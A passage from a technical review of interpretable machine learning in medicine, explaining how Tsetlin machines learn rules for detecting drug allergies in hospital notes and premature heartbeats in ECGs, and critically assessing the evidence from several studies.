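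Accuracy also varies between runs. On Deng and colleagues' intensive care data, one version of their method explained an average of 57% of the variation in the outcome, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a single run could produce a good model or a poor one. The version they preferred averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of 9 points.

A method can be similarly accurate on every run and still produce different formulas, because many different rules can predict almost equally well, as the Dutch primary-care study found. Large datasets may make the formulas more consistent. When EVOTER learned to recognise physical activities from 10,299 smartphone recordings, 88% of the features it selected were the same across ten runs, compared with 6% expected by chance. FEAT had far fewer cases of resistant hypertension to learn from.

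Repeating the search on resampled patients and counting how often each term appears can help show whether a term was selected by chance. Calcium would deserve a clinical explanation if it appeared in 45 of 50 hypertension models, but if it appeared in only five, its selection would be an accident and there would be no reason to explain it by patients taking their pills.

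## Drug allergies in hospital notes: how a Tsetlin machine learns rules

FEAT's formula for resistant hypertension included the number of times a patient's notes mentioned the disease, but its other terms came from prescriptions, blood pressure and blood tests. Some facts appear only in the notes. For example, an anaesthetist needs to know about drug allergies before an operation, and the only warning may be one sentence in a record of several hundred documents.

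Berge, Granmo and colleagues at the University of Agder and Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway tried to recognise patients with allergies from the words in their records (*Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization*, 2018). They used a Tsetlin machine, a method Ole-Christoffer Granmo had introduced earlier that year. It learns AND-clauses, which are rules that match when all their conditions hold, and classifies a text by their votes. It is named after Michael Tsetlin, who invented its simple learning automata in the Soviet Union around 1960.

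### Clauses that vote

The team gave each term in the vocabulary a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 if the term occurs in a text and 0 if not. Researchers call this a bag of words because it ignores word order. Unlike age or blood pressure, these variables need no cut-offs. Each word provides two literals, such as "penicillin" for texts that contain the word and NOT "penicillin" for texts that lack it.

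The paper's first example of a clause is "rash" AND "reaction" AND "penicillin", which matches any text that contains all three words, however far apart they are. Only clauses that match the text vote. Half of the clauses are positive and vote for an allergy, and the other half are negative and vote against one. The machine subtracts the negative votes from the positive ones and predicts an allergy if the result is above zero.

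This fictitious machine has four clauses:

```
+ reacts AND voltaren
+ rash AND penicillin
- tolerates AND penicillin
- NOT reacts AND NOT rash
```

The note "Reacts to Voltaren with a rash. Tolerates penicillin." matches the first three clauses but not the fourth, so the vote is 2 − 1 = 1 and the machine correctly predicts an allergy. However, the second clause matched for the wrong reason, because the painkiller Voltaren caused the rash.

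Tsetlin clauses are AND-statements. Berge and colleagues say that the clauses form a formula in "conjunctive normal form", but that term means OR-statements joined by AND, such as (reacts OR rash) AND (Voltaren OR penicillin). EXPLORE also uses AND-statements, but it joins them with OR, so one match is enough for a positive prediction. A Tsetlin machine's last step is a sum with a cut-off, as in a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, so negative clauses can outvote a positive one. Explaining a prediction fully therefore means listing every clause that matched.

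### Two automata for each word

For each clause, a separate Tsetlin automaton decides whether to include each literal. The automaton is a counter, which had 200 states in the allergy study. In states 1 to 100 it excludes its literal from the clause, and in states 101 to 200 it includes it. An automaton in state 100 will include its literal after one step up, while an automaton in state 1 needs 100 steps. The distance from the middle therefore reflects how consistently the training texts have supported the current choice.

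Each clause has two automata for every word, one for the word and one for its negation. The allergy model had 38,876 features and 500 clauses, so it had about 39 million automata (38,876 × 2 × 500).

The machine trains on one labelled text at a time. It finds which clauses match the text, adds up their votes, and moves some automata up or down one state. A move away from the middle is a reward, because it strengthens the automaton's current choice, and a move towards the middle is a penalty.

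### Type I and Type II feedback

Two sets of probabilities control these moves. Type I feedback trains a clause to match texts of the kind it votes for, and Type II feedback trains it not to match the others. A positive clause gets Type I feedback from texts about allergic patients and Type II feedback from the rest. For negative clauses the two are swapped, as Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo explain in *torchtsetlin* (2026), a paper about a new software library for these machines.

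In this table, "up" means towards including the literal and "down" means towards excluding it.

| Situation | Type I feedback | Type II feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clause matches, literal is true | Up, with probability (s − 1)/s | No move |
| Clause matches, literal is false | Down, with probability 1/s | Up, always |
| Clause does not match | Down, with probability 1/s | No move |

The user chooses the specificity s. In the allergy study, s was 3, so an upward Type I move had a probability of 2/3 and a downward one had a probability of 1/3. The upward moves add literals that are true of the current text. On their own, they would eventually make the clause memorise that text, and the downward moves counteract this.

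The value of s determines how general the clauses become. Suppose a clause containing a certain word would match a share q of the allergy texts that give it feedback. The word's automaton then moves up with probability q × (s − 1)/s and down with probability (1 − q)/s. The two probabilities are equal when q = 1/s, so with s = 3, a word tends to enter a clause and stay there as long as the clause still matches more than a third of those texts. For a set of film reviews, the same researchers used s = 27, which allows clauses that match only about 4% of the texts.

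Type II feedback is simpler. If a positive clause matches a text about a patient without allergies, adding any literal that is false for this text would stop the match, so the machine moves all such literals one step up.

If every clause got feedback from every text, many clauses would learn the same common pattern. The threshold T prevents this by making feedback rarer as the vote approaches the right answer. For each positive clause, the probability of feedback is

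- (T − vote)/2T for Type I, if the patient has an allergy
- (T + vote)/2T for Type II, if the patient has none

where the machine treats votes above T as T and votes below −T as −T. The allergy study used T = 25. If the vote on an allergy note is 10, each positive clause gets Type I feedback with probability (25 − 10)/50 = 0.3. At a vote of 25 the probability is zero, so the remaining clauses are free to learn about patients whom the machine still misses. A vote of 10 for a patient without allergies is a mistake, and the probability of Type II feedback is then (25 + 10)/50 = 0.7.

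### How "reacts" gains two more conditions

The 2018 paper follows one positive clause through several notes. The clause starts with only the word "reacts", whose automaton is near state 200. The automaton for "Voltaren" is in state 100, so it only just excludes the word, and the automaton for "to" is in state 1.

The first note contains "reacts to Voltaren" and belongs to a patient with an allergy. The clause matches, so Type I feedback can move all three words up. "Voltaren" goes from 100 to 101 and enters the clause, which becomes "reacts" AND "Voltaren". One step is not enough to bring "to" into the clause. If the vote on this note was 10, the probability of adding "Voltaren" was 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, so adding it might take several such notes.

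Another allergy note contains "reacts" and "Apocillin", a brand of penicillin, but not "Voltaren", so the first clause does not match it. A second positive clause, which still contains only "reacts", matches the note and gains "Apocillin" in the same way, so the two clauses now cover different drugs.

A later note contains "reacts", "Voltaren" and "not", and this patient has no allergy. The first clause matches, which is a mistake, so Type II feedback moves up every literal that is false for this note. One of them is NOT "not". Its automaton was closest to the boundary, so it enters the clause:

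```
reacts AND voltaren AND NOT not
```

The clause no longer matches the note. Any false literal in state 100 would have entered the clause, so this change doesn't show that the machine has learned anything about negation. If the note did not contain "Monday", for example, the clause could have become "reacts" AND "Voltaren" AND "Monday". Further training would probably remove "Monday", because few allergy notes contain all three words and Type I feedback would lower its state again.

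Useless negations are harder to remove. Most of the 38,876 features are absent from any one record, so their negations are true, and Type I feedback moves them up whenever the clause matches. Requiring a rare word to be absent hardly changes which patients the clause covers, so the condition is likely to stay. A learned clause may therefore be much longer than the three conditions in the example. Thambawita and colleagues include a setting that discourages clauses from exceeding a chosen number of literals.

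### The allergy results

Berge and colleagues compared the Tsetlin machine with eight other methods, using tenfold cross-validation repeated ten times. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. The nearest-neighbour method gives a record the label of the most similar training records. StarSpace learns a list of numbers to represent each word. All values are percentages.

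| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 65.0 | 76.2 | 69.9 ± 6.6 |
| Logistic regression | 73.4 | 66.9 | 69.6 ± 7.2 |
| Tsetlin machine | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.3 ± 8.1 |
| Neural network | 70.3 | 67.1 | 67.2 ± 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 69.3 | 59.7 | 63.7 ± 8.0 |
| StarSpace | 61.7 | 59.8 | 59.3 ± 9.0 |
| Random forest | 63.0 | 56.1 | 58.9 ± 8.4 |
| Decision tree | 59.7 | 57.3 | 57.9 ± 8.7 |
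| Nearest neighbours | 68.0 | 36.8 | 47.1 ± 11.4 |

The Tsetlin machine came third, 0.6 points behind naive Bayes and 0.3 behind logistic regression. The spreads of about 7 to 11 points are too large to rank these three methods and the neural network. The Tsetlin machine's 11.4-point lead over the decision tree is much better evidence of a real difference. The decision tree is the only other model here made of rules a person could follow.

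The paper calls the spreads 95% confidence intervals in one place and standard deviations in another. They are probably standard deviations across the test folds. The study does not report the number of patients, but it probably used the same 430 records that *Combining unsupervised, supervised and rule-based learning* (Berge, Granmo and colleagues, 2023) used later, since the hospital, task and test procedure were the same. Each test fold would then contain only 43 patients, so one or two extra mistakes would change its F1 score noticeably. The average of 100 folds is more stable than a single fold, but the folds all reuse the same patients.

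The abstract describes the results more favorably than the clinical table suggests. It calls the comparison "quite conclusive" and says that the Tsetlin machine matched or beat all the other methods, which is defensible if a small deficit counts as a match. It also says that the machine had the best average precision and recall across the three datasets (clinical records, film reviews and newsgroup messages). In the paper's tables, the machine did have the highest average precision, at 86.7% compared with 86.4% for logistic regression. But if the two versions of naive Bayes count as one method, naive Bayes had a higher average recall than the Tsetlin machine, at 86.8% compared with 86.1%.

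The researchers tested long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are neural networks that read words in order, only on the film reviews, though a reader of the abstract might assume that the Tsetlin machine beat them at finding allergies. The clinical table includes no LSTM or gradient-boosted trees, so it can't show how the Tsetlin machine compares with the usual strong alternatives.

The later study partly fills this gap with neural network results on the 430 records. An LSTM had an F1 score of 64.1%, below the 68.4% for naive Bayes, and the best network without extra help scored 68.6%. A few hundred labelled patients were probably too few for these networks to benefit from word order.

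The good results for naive Bayes and logistic regression suggest that combinations of words added little on this task, or that there was too little data to learn them. Logistic regression also did well on the Leiden intensive care data, where it matched XGBoost. A Tsetlin machine can represent rules that no weighted sum of single words can. One standard test uses the rule "exactly one of two features is present", with ten irrelevant features added and 40% of the training examples labelled wrongly. Thambawita and colleagues report that their machine recovered the rule and classified every correctly labelled test example. Allergy notes seem to contain few patterns of this type and far more than ten irrelevant words.

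Berge and colleagues also trained the allergy model for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100. Accuracy peaked at 79.1% on pass 294 and later settled at around 70%. They rightly suspected that the peak was a chance fit to the test patients and did not use it as their main result.

The paper prints none of the 500 clauses the machine learned from the records. Its argument for readability rests on the worked example with "reacts" and "Voltaren", and it includes no test of whether clinicians could understand the real clauses or find faults in them.

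### What a bag of words cannot express

The notes "Allergic to Voltaren, not asthmatic" and "Asthmatic, not allergic to Voltaren" contain the same five words, so any model that uses only a bag of words must give them the same prediction. This applies to boosted trees and logistic regression as well as Tsetlin machines. The clause "allergic" AND "Voltaren" AND NOT "not" matches neither note, so it correctly excludes the second but misses the allergy in the first.

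The Norwegian researchers reduced this problem by splitting the text into four-word phrases as well as single words, so that "not allergic to Voltaren" can be a feature. However, every drug and every misspelling needs a separate phrase. The hospital's notes contained 33 misspellings of "penicillin" alone, and the machine can learn almost nothing from a phrase that occurs in one or two records.

Long records make this problem worse. The 430 patients had 76,319 documents, about 177 each, and their records averaged roughly 37,000 words. Nearly every record that long contains the word "not", so the clause from the worked example would hardly ever match. The paper's example works because it uses only a short piece of each note.

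Even without the negation, a clause can mislead when it covers a whole record. The clause "reacts" AND "Voltaren" would match a patient whose eye examination notes say "reacts to light" and who was prescribed Voltaren several years later. A clinician would naturally read the clause as evidence of an allergy to Voltaren, but it shows only that both words occur somewhere in the record. The trace would give the wrong impression even though it shows exactly how the model made its prediction.

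A bag of words also leaves out who had the reaction and when. It can't distinguish a patient's allergy from their mother's, or a current allergy from one that a doctor ruled out ten years ago.

Some of these limits come from how the text is represented, not from the clauses themselves. Thambawita and colleagues provide a version in which a clause slides along a sequence and matches if any short stretch fits. Such a clause could require "reacts" and "Voltaren" to occur within the same few words, with no "not" among them. In 2018 Berge and colleagues listed a similar idea, learning from small windows of text, as future work.

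### The search tool the hospital used

Sørlandet Hospital introduced the Information System for Clinical Concept Searching (ICCS) to find allergies. ICCS combined automatically learned vocabulary with rules that people wrote, and was not a Tsetlin machine. Berge and colleagues describe how it works in the 2023 methods paper.

An algorithm first learned which words occur in similar contexts, using 863,937 notes from 9,267 orthopaedic patients. Clinicians could then enter a few drug names, get back a list of similar terms, including misspellings and brand names, and correct the list. One search found 1,853 drug terms. The full vocabulary for allergies had about 7,000 words and phrases.

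A list of words is not enough, because notes mention drugs for many reasons. The team therefore added 35 rules, including these:

- A drug name counts only if a word for a reaction or symptom is close by, in the same sentence or within about six words of it in the next one.
- "Anaphylaxis" counts on its own.
- "Does not react to penicillin" is a negative finding.
- "Reacts to light" in an eye examination does not count.
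- Text under the heading "Allergies" gets special treatment.

These rules capture much of the information that a bag of words loses. When a user reports a mistake, someone can easily fix the responsible rule without retraining anything. In this respect ICCS is more like MYCIN than a rule learner, although its vocabulary is built automatically, which removes part of the work that made older systems expensive.

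On the 430 records, ICCS had a precision of 92.6%, a recall of 97.9% and an F1 score of 95.1%. The best of the 27 alternatives, a neural network with pre-trained word representations, scored 74.1%. The Tsetlin machine was not among them. However, ICCS had an advantage in this comparison. It searched each record for allergy information, and a person then used what it found to classify the patient as allergic or not. The networks had to classify patients by themselves after training on about 390 labelled records. The result supports giving clinicians a search tool with expert rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules alone would classify patients that well.

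The researchers also prefer expert rules because, in their experience, learning algorithms sometimes relied on the name of a doctor who treated many allergy patients. This pattern may predict well within one hospital, but it would fail as soon as the doctor left. A reader would notice the name in a short list of clauses but would find it much harder to spot among 500 long ones.

*Machine learning-driven clinical decision support system for concept-based searching* (Berge, Granmo and colleagues, 2023) reports a field trial in the hospital's anaesthesia and intensive care department from May to August 2017. ICCS took 10 to 15 seconds to search a record of about 400 documents, which would take a person hours to read. In total, 81 people logged in 728 times. Half of them logged in four times or fewer, while 11 people from the clinic that assesses patients before surgery accounted for 54% of the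 logins.

The researchers surveyed 8 doctors and 44 nurses, and all responded. 98% had a positive attitude to the system and 96% said its information was correct and meaningful, though 12% considered false alarms a disadvantage. Two clinicians said in interviews that they had at first used the system only for patients with known allergies, but began using it for everyone after it found severe allergies they had not known about.

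The paper concludes that the system increases allergy detection. Those accounts make this likely, but the trial did not measure it. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody counted the allergies that staff found with and without the system. The interviews suggested that some users may already have relied on the system too much. In an earlier test its recall was 92.6%, so it missed about one in 14 relevant findings. The hospital kept the system in regular use in the department after the trial.

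This trial did not use the Tsetlin machine, because it ended before Granmo published the method. The two projects are easy to confuse because they share a hospital, a task and several researchers. The University of Agder's *Artificial intelligence can help doctors*, a notice from before the trial, describes a self-learning language tool that Granmo had developed, but that tool was the earlier method for learning vocabulary. In 2018 the team hoped to build Tsetlin machines into clinical decision support, but the 2023 papers describe a system without one. The trial therefore shows that clinicians welcomed a transparent search tool, but not how they would respond to learned clauses.

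### Neural networks and language models for clinical text

*A Comparison of Rule-Based and Deep Learning Models for Patient Phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2017), an older study of other conditions, found a clear advantage for neural networks. Clinicians had labelled 1,610 discharge summaries from an American hospital for ten conditions, including depression, obesity and advanced cancer. The study used these summaries to compare a convolutional network, which learns to recognise phrases of two to five words, with models based on a program that extracts medical concepts from text and detects negation.

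The network had the highest F1 score for all ten conditions, with a lead over the best alternative that ranged from 2 points for chronic pain to 37 for obesity. The obesity result needs caution because, judging by the recall figures, only about 20 test patients had the condition, so each patient changed recall by about five points. The "rule-based" models in the title contained few rules in the sense of this report. They used logistic regression or random forests to predict each condition from the extracted concepts, sometimes after clinicians had removed irrelevant ones.

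Gehrmann and colleagues argued that their network was about as interpretable as the concept-based models because they could list the phrases that contributed most to its predictions. For alcohol abuse, the list included "EtOH abuse", a common abbreviation, but also "Consciousness Alert" and "Drug Reactions Attending", which look like standard text from the hospital's forms. The list is a post-hoc explanation and does not show how the network combines the phrases, but it was useful because it revealed patterns that a clinician should question. The concept-based model, oddly, gave more weight to "victim of abuse" than to "alcohol abuse".

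These results predate large language models, which can use word order and negation across a whole passage and can often answer a question about a note without any labelled examples. The Norwegian team did not test them, and in 2023 Berge and colleagues wrote that training them would require more data than the rules on access to patient records allowed. This is less of an obstacle now, because a hospital can run an existing language model on its own computers instead of training one. A fair test on the allergy records would compare such a model with the 35 written rules and with learned clauses. Either the same person would make the final decision for all three methods, or no person would for any of them.

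Tsetlin machines have become much faster since 2018 but not clearly more accurate on bags of words. The main evidence comes from IMDb, a public collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The 2018 study reported 89.2% accuracy on it. In November 2026, Thambawita and colleagues reported 88.29%, using 5,000 one- and two-word features and 10,000 clauses for each of the two classes. The total of 20,000 clauses is too many for anyone to read. They used settings from earlier work without tuning them, so the small drop in accuracy does not mean the method got worse. One pass through the training data took about 4 seconds, compared with 21 for an older program on the same graphics processor.

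As in the allergy study, results on this benchmark depended on when training stopped. In every run, the older program reached nearly 88% and then fluctuated, and its final average was 81.27%. Anyone who trains a Tsetlin machine should decide in advance when to stop, or use separate validation data to choose the stopping point.

### Adding a language model's vocabulary to the clauses

A bag of words treats "immunosuppression" and "suppressed immunity" as unrelated. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, published in April 2026, use a language model to supply such connections during training:

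1. GPT-4o divides each class into more specific reasons, such as "positive because of the plot" for film reviews.
2. It writes 200 artificial texts for each reason, starting with short, typical sentences and then adding variety.
3. A Tsetlin machine without negated literals learns from these texts which words indicate each reason.
4. For every real text, this machine picks the reasons that seem to apply and adds their typical words to the text's features.
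5. An ordinary Tsetlin machine learns to classify the real texts with the added features.

The finished classifier runs without the language model. Gao and colleagues compared it with a plain Tsetlin machine and with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The scores are percentages, with F1 for the last dataset and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Plain Tsetlin machine | With added words | BERT |
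|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 88.34 | 93.10 | 94.75 |
| Reuters, 8 topics | 96.16 | 97.88 | 97.49 |
| Reuters, 52 topics | 84.62 | 94.45 | 94.26 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.62 | 92.10 | 93.46 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 75.61 | 85.24 | 94.00 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 77.42 | 81.90 | 82.90 |

The added words helped on every dataset, and on five of the six the result was within two points of BERT. On the sixth, made up of single sentences from film reviews, it was almost nine points below BERT. I would expect a bag of words to do worst on such data, because a short sentence gives few clues and its meaning often depends on how the words fit together.

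The scores for BERT and the plain machine came from earlier publications, so differences in data preparation may explain part of the gaps. Gao and colleagues did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the artificial texts. BERT is old and small by current standards, and matching it does not show that clauses can match the language models of 2026. None of the datasets contains hospital notes.

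The cancer example in the paper shows a serious problem for clinical use. The plain machine misclassified the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression." The new method added "immune", "suppression", "evasion" and related words to its features, so the clause "immune" AND "suppression" matched, and the classifier linked the sentence to immune evasion, one of the processes by which cancers grow. Gao and colleagues present this as a correction, and it may agree with the dataset's label, which concerns the topic of a research abstract, but the sentence reports no evidence of immunosuppression. They acknowledge that a machine without negated literals is less able to represent negation.

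The added words also mean that a clause can match words that aren't in the text. The clause "immune" AND "suppression" matched a sentence that contains neither word. To check the prediction, a clinician would have to find out which words the first machine added and why. For allergies, the method might add "reaction" and "rash" to a note that says "no problems with penicillin", and a clause could then match on those words.

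## Abnormal heartbeats in the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage between electrodes on the skin. A normal heartbeat begins with a small bump, the P wave, when the upper chambers activate. The ventricles, the main pumping chambers, then activate and produce a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex. A T wave appears as they recover. A premature ventricular contraction (PVC) is a beat that starts in the ventricles before the next normal beat is due. It usually has a wide QRS complex and no P wave before it.

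Many healthy people have occasional premature ventricular contractions (PVCs), but frequent ones can be a warning sign, especially in patients with heart disease. Doctors look for them in recordings that last a day or more. At 70 beats a minute, a one-day recording contains about 100,000 beats, so software does most of the counting.

### From a voltage trace to yes-or-no features

The words in the allergy notes were already yes-or-no features, but a voltage is not. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, the usual test data for heartbeat classification, stores 360 voltages per second, so a window of 0.7 seconds around one beat contains 252 of them. One way to Booleanise them is thermometer encoding, which compares each voltage with a series of cut-offs:

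| Voltage (mV) | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These four cut-offs turn the window into 1,008 features. They give the first two voltages the same code, although the difference between them could be a sign of a heart attack. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, normally lies level with the baseline. In the master's thesis *Interpretability Guided ECG Denoising with Tsetlin Machines*, Maselli (2025) notes that a shift of only 0.1 mV there is clinically significant. Cut-offs every 0.05 mV from −1 to 2 mV would preserve such a shift but produce 15,372 features per beat.

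Finer cut-offs also make the features more sensitive to noise. Breathing makes the whole trace drift slowly up and down. A drift of 0.1 mV would raise a reading of 0.20 mV to 0.30 mV and switch on the first feature in the table, although nothing in the heart had changed.

Cutting the recording into single beats also discards timing. If every window is centred on its own spike and contains no other beat, a model cannot detect whether the beat came early, which is part of the definition of a PVC. Developers can keep this information by using longer windows or adding the time since the previous beat as a feature.

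*A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) describes a bendable chip for wearable devices. A planned module would convert a live ECG into threshold crossings and markers for the interval between heartbeats, keeping the signal's timing but losing most of its shape. The developers had tested the chip on images but not yet on real ECGs.

### A Tsetlin machine against convolutional networks

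In *Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-based Premature Ventricular Contraction Identification*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a Tsetlin machine to recognise PVCs in the MIT-BIH recordings and reported that it performed about as well as convolutional neural networks. According to Maselli, the input was a black-and-white picture of each heartbeat, with every pixel used as a yes-or-no feature, and the accuracies were 98.6% for the Tsetlin machine and 98.9% for the networks.

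Over a day of 100,000 beats, those figures would mean about 1,400 errors for the Tsetlin machine and 1,100 for the networks. Accuracy does not distinguish missed PVCs from false alarms. If 7% of beats were PVCs, a program that called every beat normal would be right 93% of the time. At the same rate, a model with 98.6% accuracy might find nearly every PVC and raise some false alarms, or miss as many as one in five. Sensitivity and precision for PVCs would be more useful for comparing the two methods.

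Zhang and colleagues also drew diagrams of the patterns that confirmed or invalidated a PVC. These two fictitious clauses show what such patterns might contain, with times measured from the peak of the spike:

```
+ over 0.3 mV 50 ms before the peak AND over 0.3 mV 50 ms after it
- over 0.1 mV 160 ms before the peak AND NOT over 0.3 mV 50 ms after it
```

The first clause, drawn on top of a heartbeat, would look like a wide spike, which is evidence for a PVC. The second would look like a P wave followed by a narrow spike, which is evidence against one. Few people would see these shapes in a list of several hundred pixel numbers, so doctors need the drawing to read the model.

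Such clauses would be more specific than a heat map, the usual post-hoc explanation for a network that reads ECGs. In an undergraduate dissertation, *Automated ECG Diagnosis using an Explainable AI Framework*, Fang (2023) points out that a cardiologist cannot tell from a highlighted ST segment whether the network responded to a raised or a lowered one. Heat maps also work badly for atrial fibrillation, because its main sign is irregular spacing across many beats. A clause about a single beat would miss that irregularity too.

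Maselli writes that the clauses allowed clinical experts to verify that the model relied on established criteria such as the width of the QRS complex. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues argue only that a doctor could readily understand and verify the diagrams, and they do not mention a test in which doctors did so.

A smaller study had weaker results. *An interpretable machine learning method for heart beat classification* (2023) used a Tsetlin machine to distinguish normal beats, PVCs and supraventricular premature beats (early beats that start above the ventricles). The data, from a Chinese research competition, were single-lead recordings of ten patients. The researchers excluded one patient who had atrial fibrillation, and average accuracy on the other nine was 84.3%.

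This figure isn't directly comparable with 98.6%, because the patients differed and there were three classes. Supraventricular premature beats are particularly hard to recognise by shape, since they usually have a narrow QRS complex like normal beats and differ mainly in timing. Excluding the patient with atrial fibrillation probably made the task easier, because early beats are hard to identify when the whole rhythm is irregular.

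### Splitting by beat and splitting by patient

Neither study's abstract states whether the training beats and the test beats came from the same patients. This can greatly change the results, because one patient's normal beats look very similar, as *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) explains. If half of a patient's beats are used for training, testing on the other half is almost the same as testing on the training data.

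Three fictitious patients each have 90 normal beats and 10 PVCs. Patient C has a left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that widens every beat. The model's only feature is QRS width, and it gives each new beat the label of the training beat closest in width.

If the researchers train on half of each patient's beats and test on the other half, every test beat is nearly identical to one in the training set, and the model scores 100%. The last three columns show the results when they instead train on two patients and test on the third.

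| Patient | Normal width | PVC width | Normal beats correct | PVCs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ms | 120 ms | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| B | 90 ms | 140 ms | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| C | 130 ms | 160 ms | 0 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 10% |

The average accuracy falls from 100% to 63%, and the model finds only a third of the PVCs. The PVCs of patients A and B look most like patient C's normal beats. Splitting the data by beat hid this because the model could recognise each patient.

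The example exaggerates the effect, since a real training set would include other patients with a bundle branch block. A possible remedy is the rule "at least 25 ms wider than this patient's median beat", which classifies all 300 beats in the example correctly. Software could calculate the median from a few minutes of recording without labeled beats.

Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, found that many published models reach artificially high accuracy by using beats from the same patients for training and testing. Results tend to get worse when researchers separate the patients. Of the 122 articles they analysed, from an initial 1,427, only a minority dealt properly with practical requirements such as this separation. The standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which the field uses to group heartbeats,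 doesn't prescribe how to divide the data.

The MIT-BIH database contains 48 half-hour recordings, or 24 hours of heartbeats, from only 47 people, made between 1975 and 1979. Its apparent size makes it easy to overlook that the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. Even splitting the data by recording could allow this, because two of the recordings come from the same person.

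Readable clauses offer little protection against overfitting to individual patients. A clause fitted too closely to the shape of one patient's PVCs would still look like a wide spike when drawn, so a cardiologist would have no reason to object to it. The 98.6% and 98.9% in the MIT-BIH comparison may both be too high for new patients, and the gap between the two methods could be larger or smaller for them.

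### Networks on longer and 12-lead recordings

Classifying single beats is easier than the tasks networks now perform. In 2017, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced a 34-layer network that diagnosed irregular rhythms from single-lead recordings of any length. The paper reports that the network did this better than a cardiologist.

A standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce 12 leads, each showing the heart's activity from a different direction. PTB-XL is a public collection of about 21,800 such recordings, with labels for heart rhythms, heart attacks, conduction faults and enlarged chambers. Fang cites a 2020 benchmark in which the best network had an average AUROC of 0.925 across all these labels.

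Newer work concentrates on foundation models, which are networks trained on large numbers of ECGs and then adapted to particular tasks. *TolerantECG* (2025), for example, is a foundation model for imperfect recordings. AIMLab, a research group at the Technion in Israel, built a network called uPVC-Net to detect PVCs across different populations, devices and leads. Many of its errors involved beats that human experts also find hard to tell from PVCs, and in several cases the expert's label was probably wrong.

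The readable models in this section classify single beats, four groups of rhythms or one disease. None has a published result here for the full range of PTB-XL diagnoses, for PVC detection across devices and leads, or for matching cardiologists at labelling rhythms in long recordings. The lack of results doesn't prove that rules would fail, because researchers have rarely tried them on such tasks. For example, none of the ten benchmarks that Thambawita and colleagues used for their Tsetlin library involves ECGs.

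The size of an ECG recording is a practical reason to expect difficulty, though. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads, each measured 500 times per second, contains 60,000 voltages. With the four cut-offs from the first table, it would have 240,000 yes-or-no features, about six times as many as the Norwegian allergy records. A doctor would also struggle to read a clause that combined voltages from particular instants in several leads.

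### Rules over named measurements

Doctors read an ECG by measuring the heart rate, the width of the QRS complex, the level of the ST segment and a few other quantities. A rule learner can use the same measurements instead of thousands of voltages, which makes its rules shorter and lets them use terms a cardiologist knows.

Rieg, Frick and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstration of the potential of white-box machine learning approaches to gain insights*, trained a C5.0 decision tree on common ECG features from 10,646 people. It distinguished four groups: atrial fibrillation or flutter, fast rhythms (tachycardias), slow but otherwise normal rhythms (sinus bradycardia) and normal rhythm. Heart rate almost defines two of these groups, because doctors call a rate below 60 beats a minute bradycardia and one above 100 tachycardia. A tree that receives the heart rate should recognise them easily. Atrial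 fibrillation is a better test because it can occur at many rates.

A person or program must first find and measure the waves. In *Automated and Interpretable Patient ECG Profiles for Disease Detection, Tracking, and Discovery* (2018), a neural network labels each part of the trace as a particular wave or segment, and a second model corrects the labels. The software then calculates the intervals and passes them to interpretable models. The researchers compared 35,466 ECGs' intervals from this software with those from a commercial program.

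The network in this design is still a black box, but a doctor can check its output against the trace. If it reports a QRS complex of 140 ms, anyone can measure the same beat with a ruler. This is much easier than checking a network's diagnosis, but few doctors will do it for every patient, and a sensible rule can still give a wrong diagnosis if the measurement is wrong.

Cardiologists judged the rules themselves in a 2024 thesis from Indonesia, Fityah's *Evaluasi Interpretabilitas Rule-Based Classifier dalam Klasifikasi Myocardial Infarction Berdasarkan Fitur Sintaksis Sinyal*. The task was to recognise myocardial infarction, or heart attack, from four voltages:

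- the peak of the Q wave, the first downward part of the QRS complex
- the J point, where the QRS complex ends
- the start of the T wave
- the peak of the T wave

Fityah trained a decision tree, the rule learner RIPPER and a rough-set classifier, which looks for small combinations of features that separate patients with different diagnoses. The cardiologists received the rules with the highest support (those covering the most cases) from each model.

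The rough-set classifier was the most accurate, and its rules mostly agreed with how doctors diagnose a heart attack, but they were more complex than the other two models' rules. The cardiologists found RIPPER's rules easiest to understand, even though these agreed less well with clinical practice. Asking doctors only whether they understand a rule therefore doesn't test whether the rule is medically correct.

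The choice of measurements made some agreement with clinical practice likely. The J point and the start of the T wave mark the two ends of the ST segment, which cardiologists examine along with the Q and T waves when they suspect a heart attack. Selecting the rules with the highest support also risks keeping a dangerous rule from the cardiologists if it affects only a small group, as the asthma rule did in pneumonia.

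Named measurements also limit what a model can discover. If a disease changes the trace in a way that has no name, rules over the standard intervals cannot use that change, while a network that reads the raw signal can. This is a disadvantage for diseases that doctors can't see on an ECG, but it should be much smaller for PVCs, whose signs are well known.

### Networks with cardiology rules built in

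Fang tried to keep both the raw signal and the textbook rules by building the rules into a neural network. They are written in first-order logic, which can make statements about any object of a certain kind. A Tsetlin clause would need a separate version for every pair of leads, but first-order logic can express a simplified criterion for a heart attack once:

```
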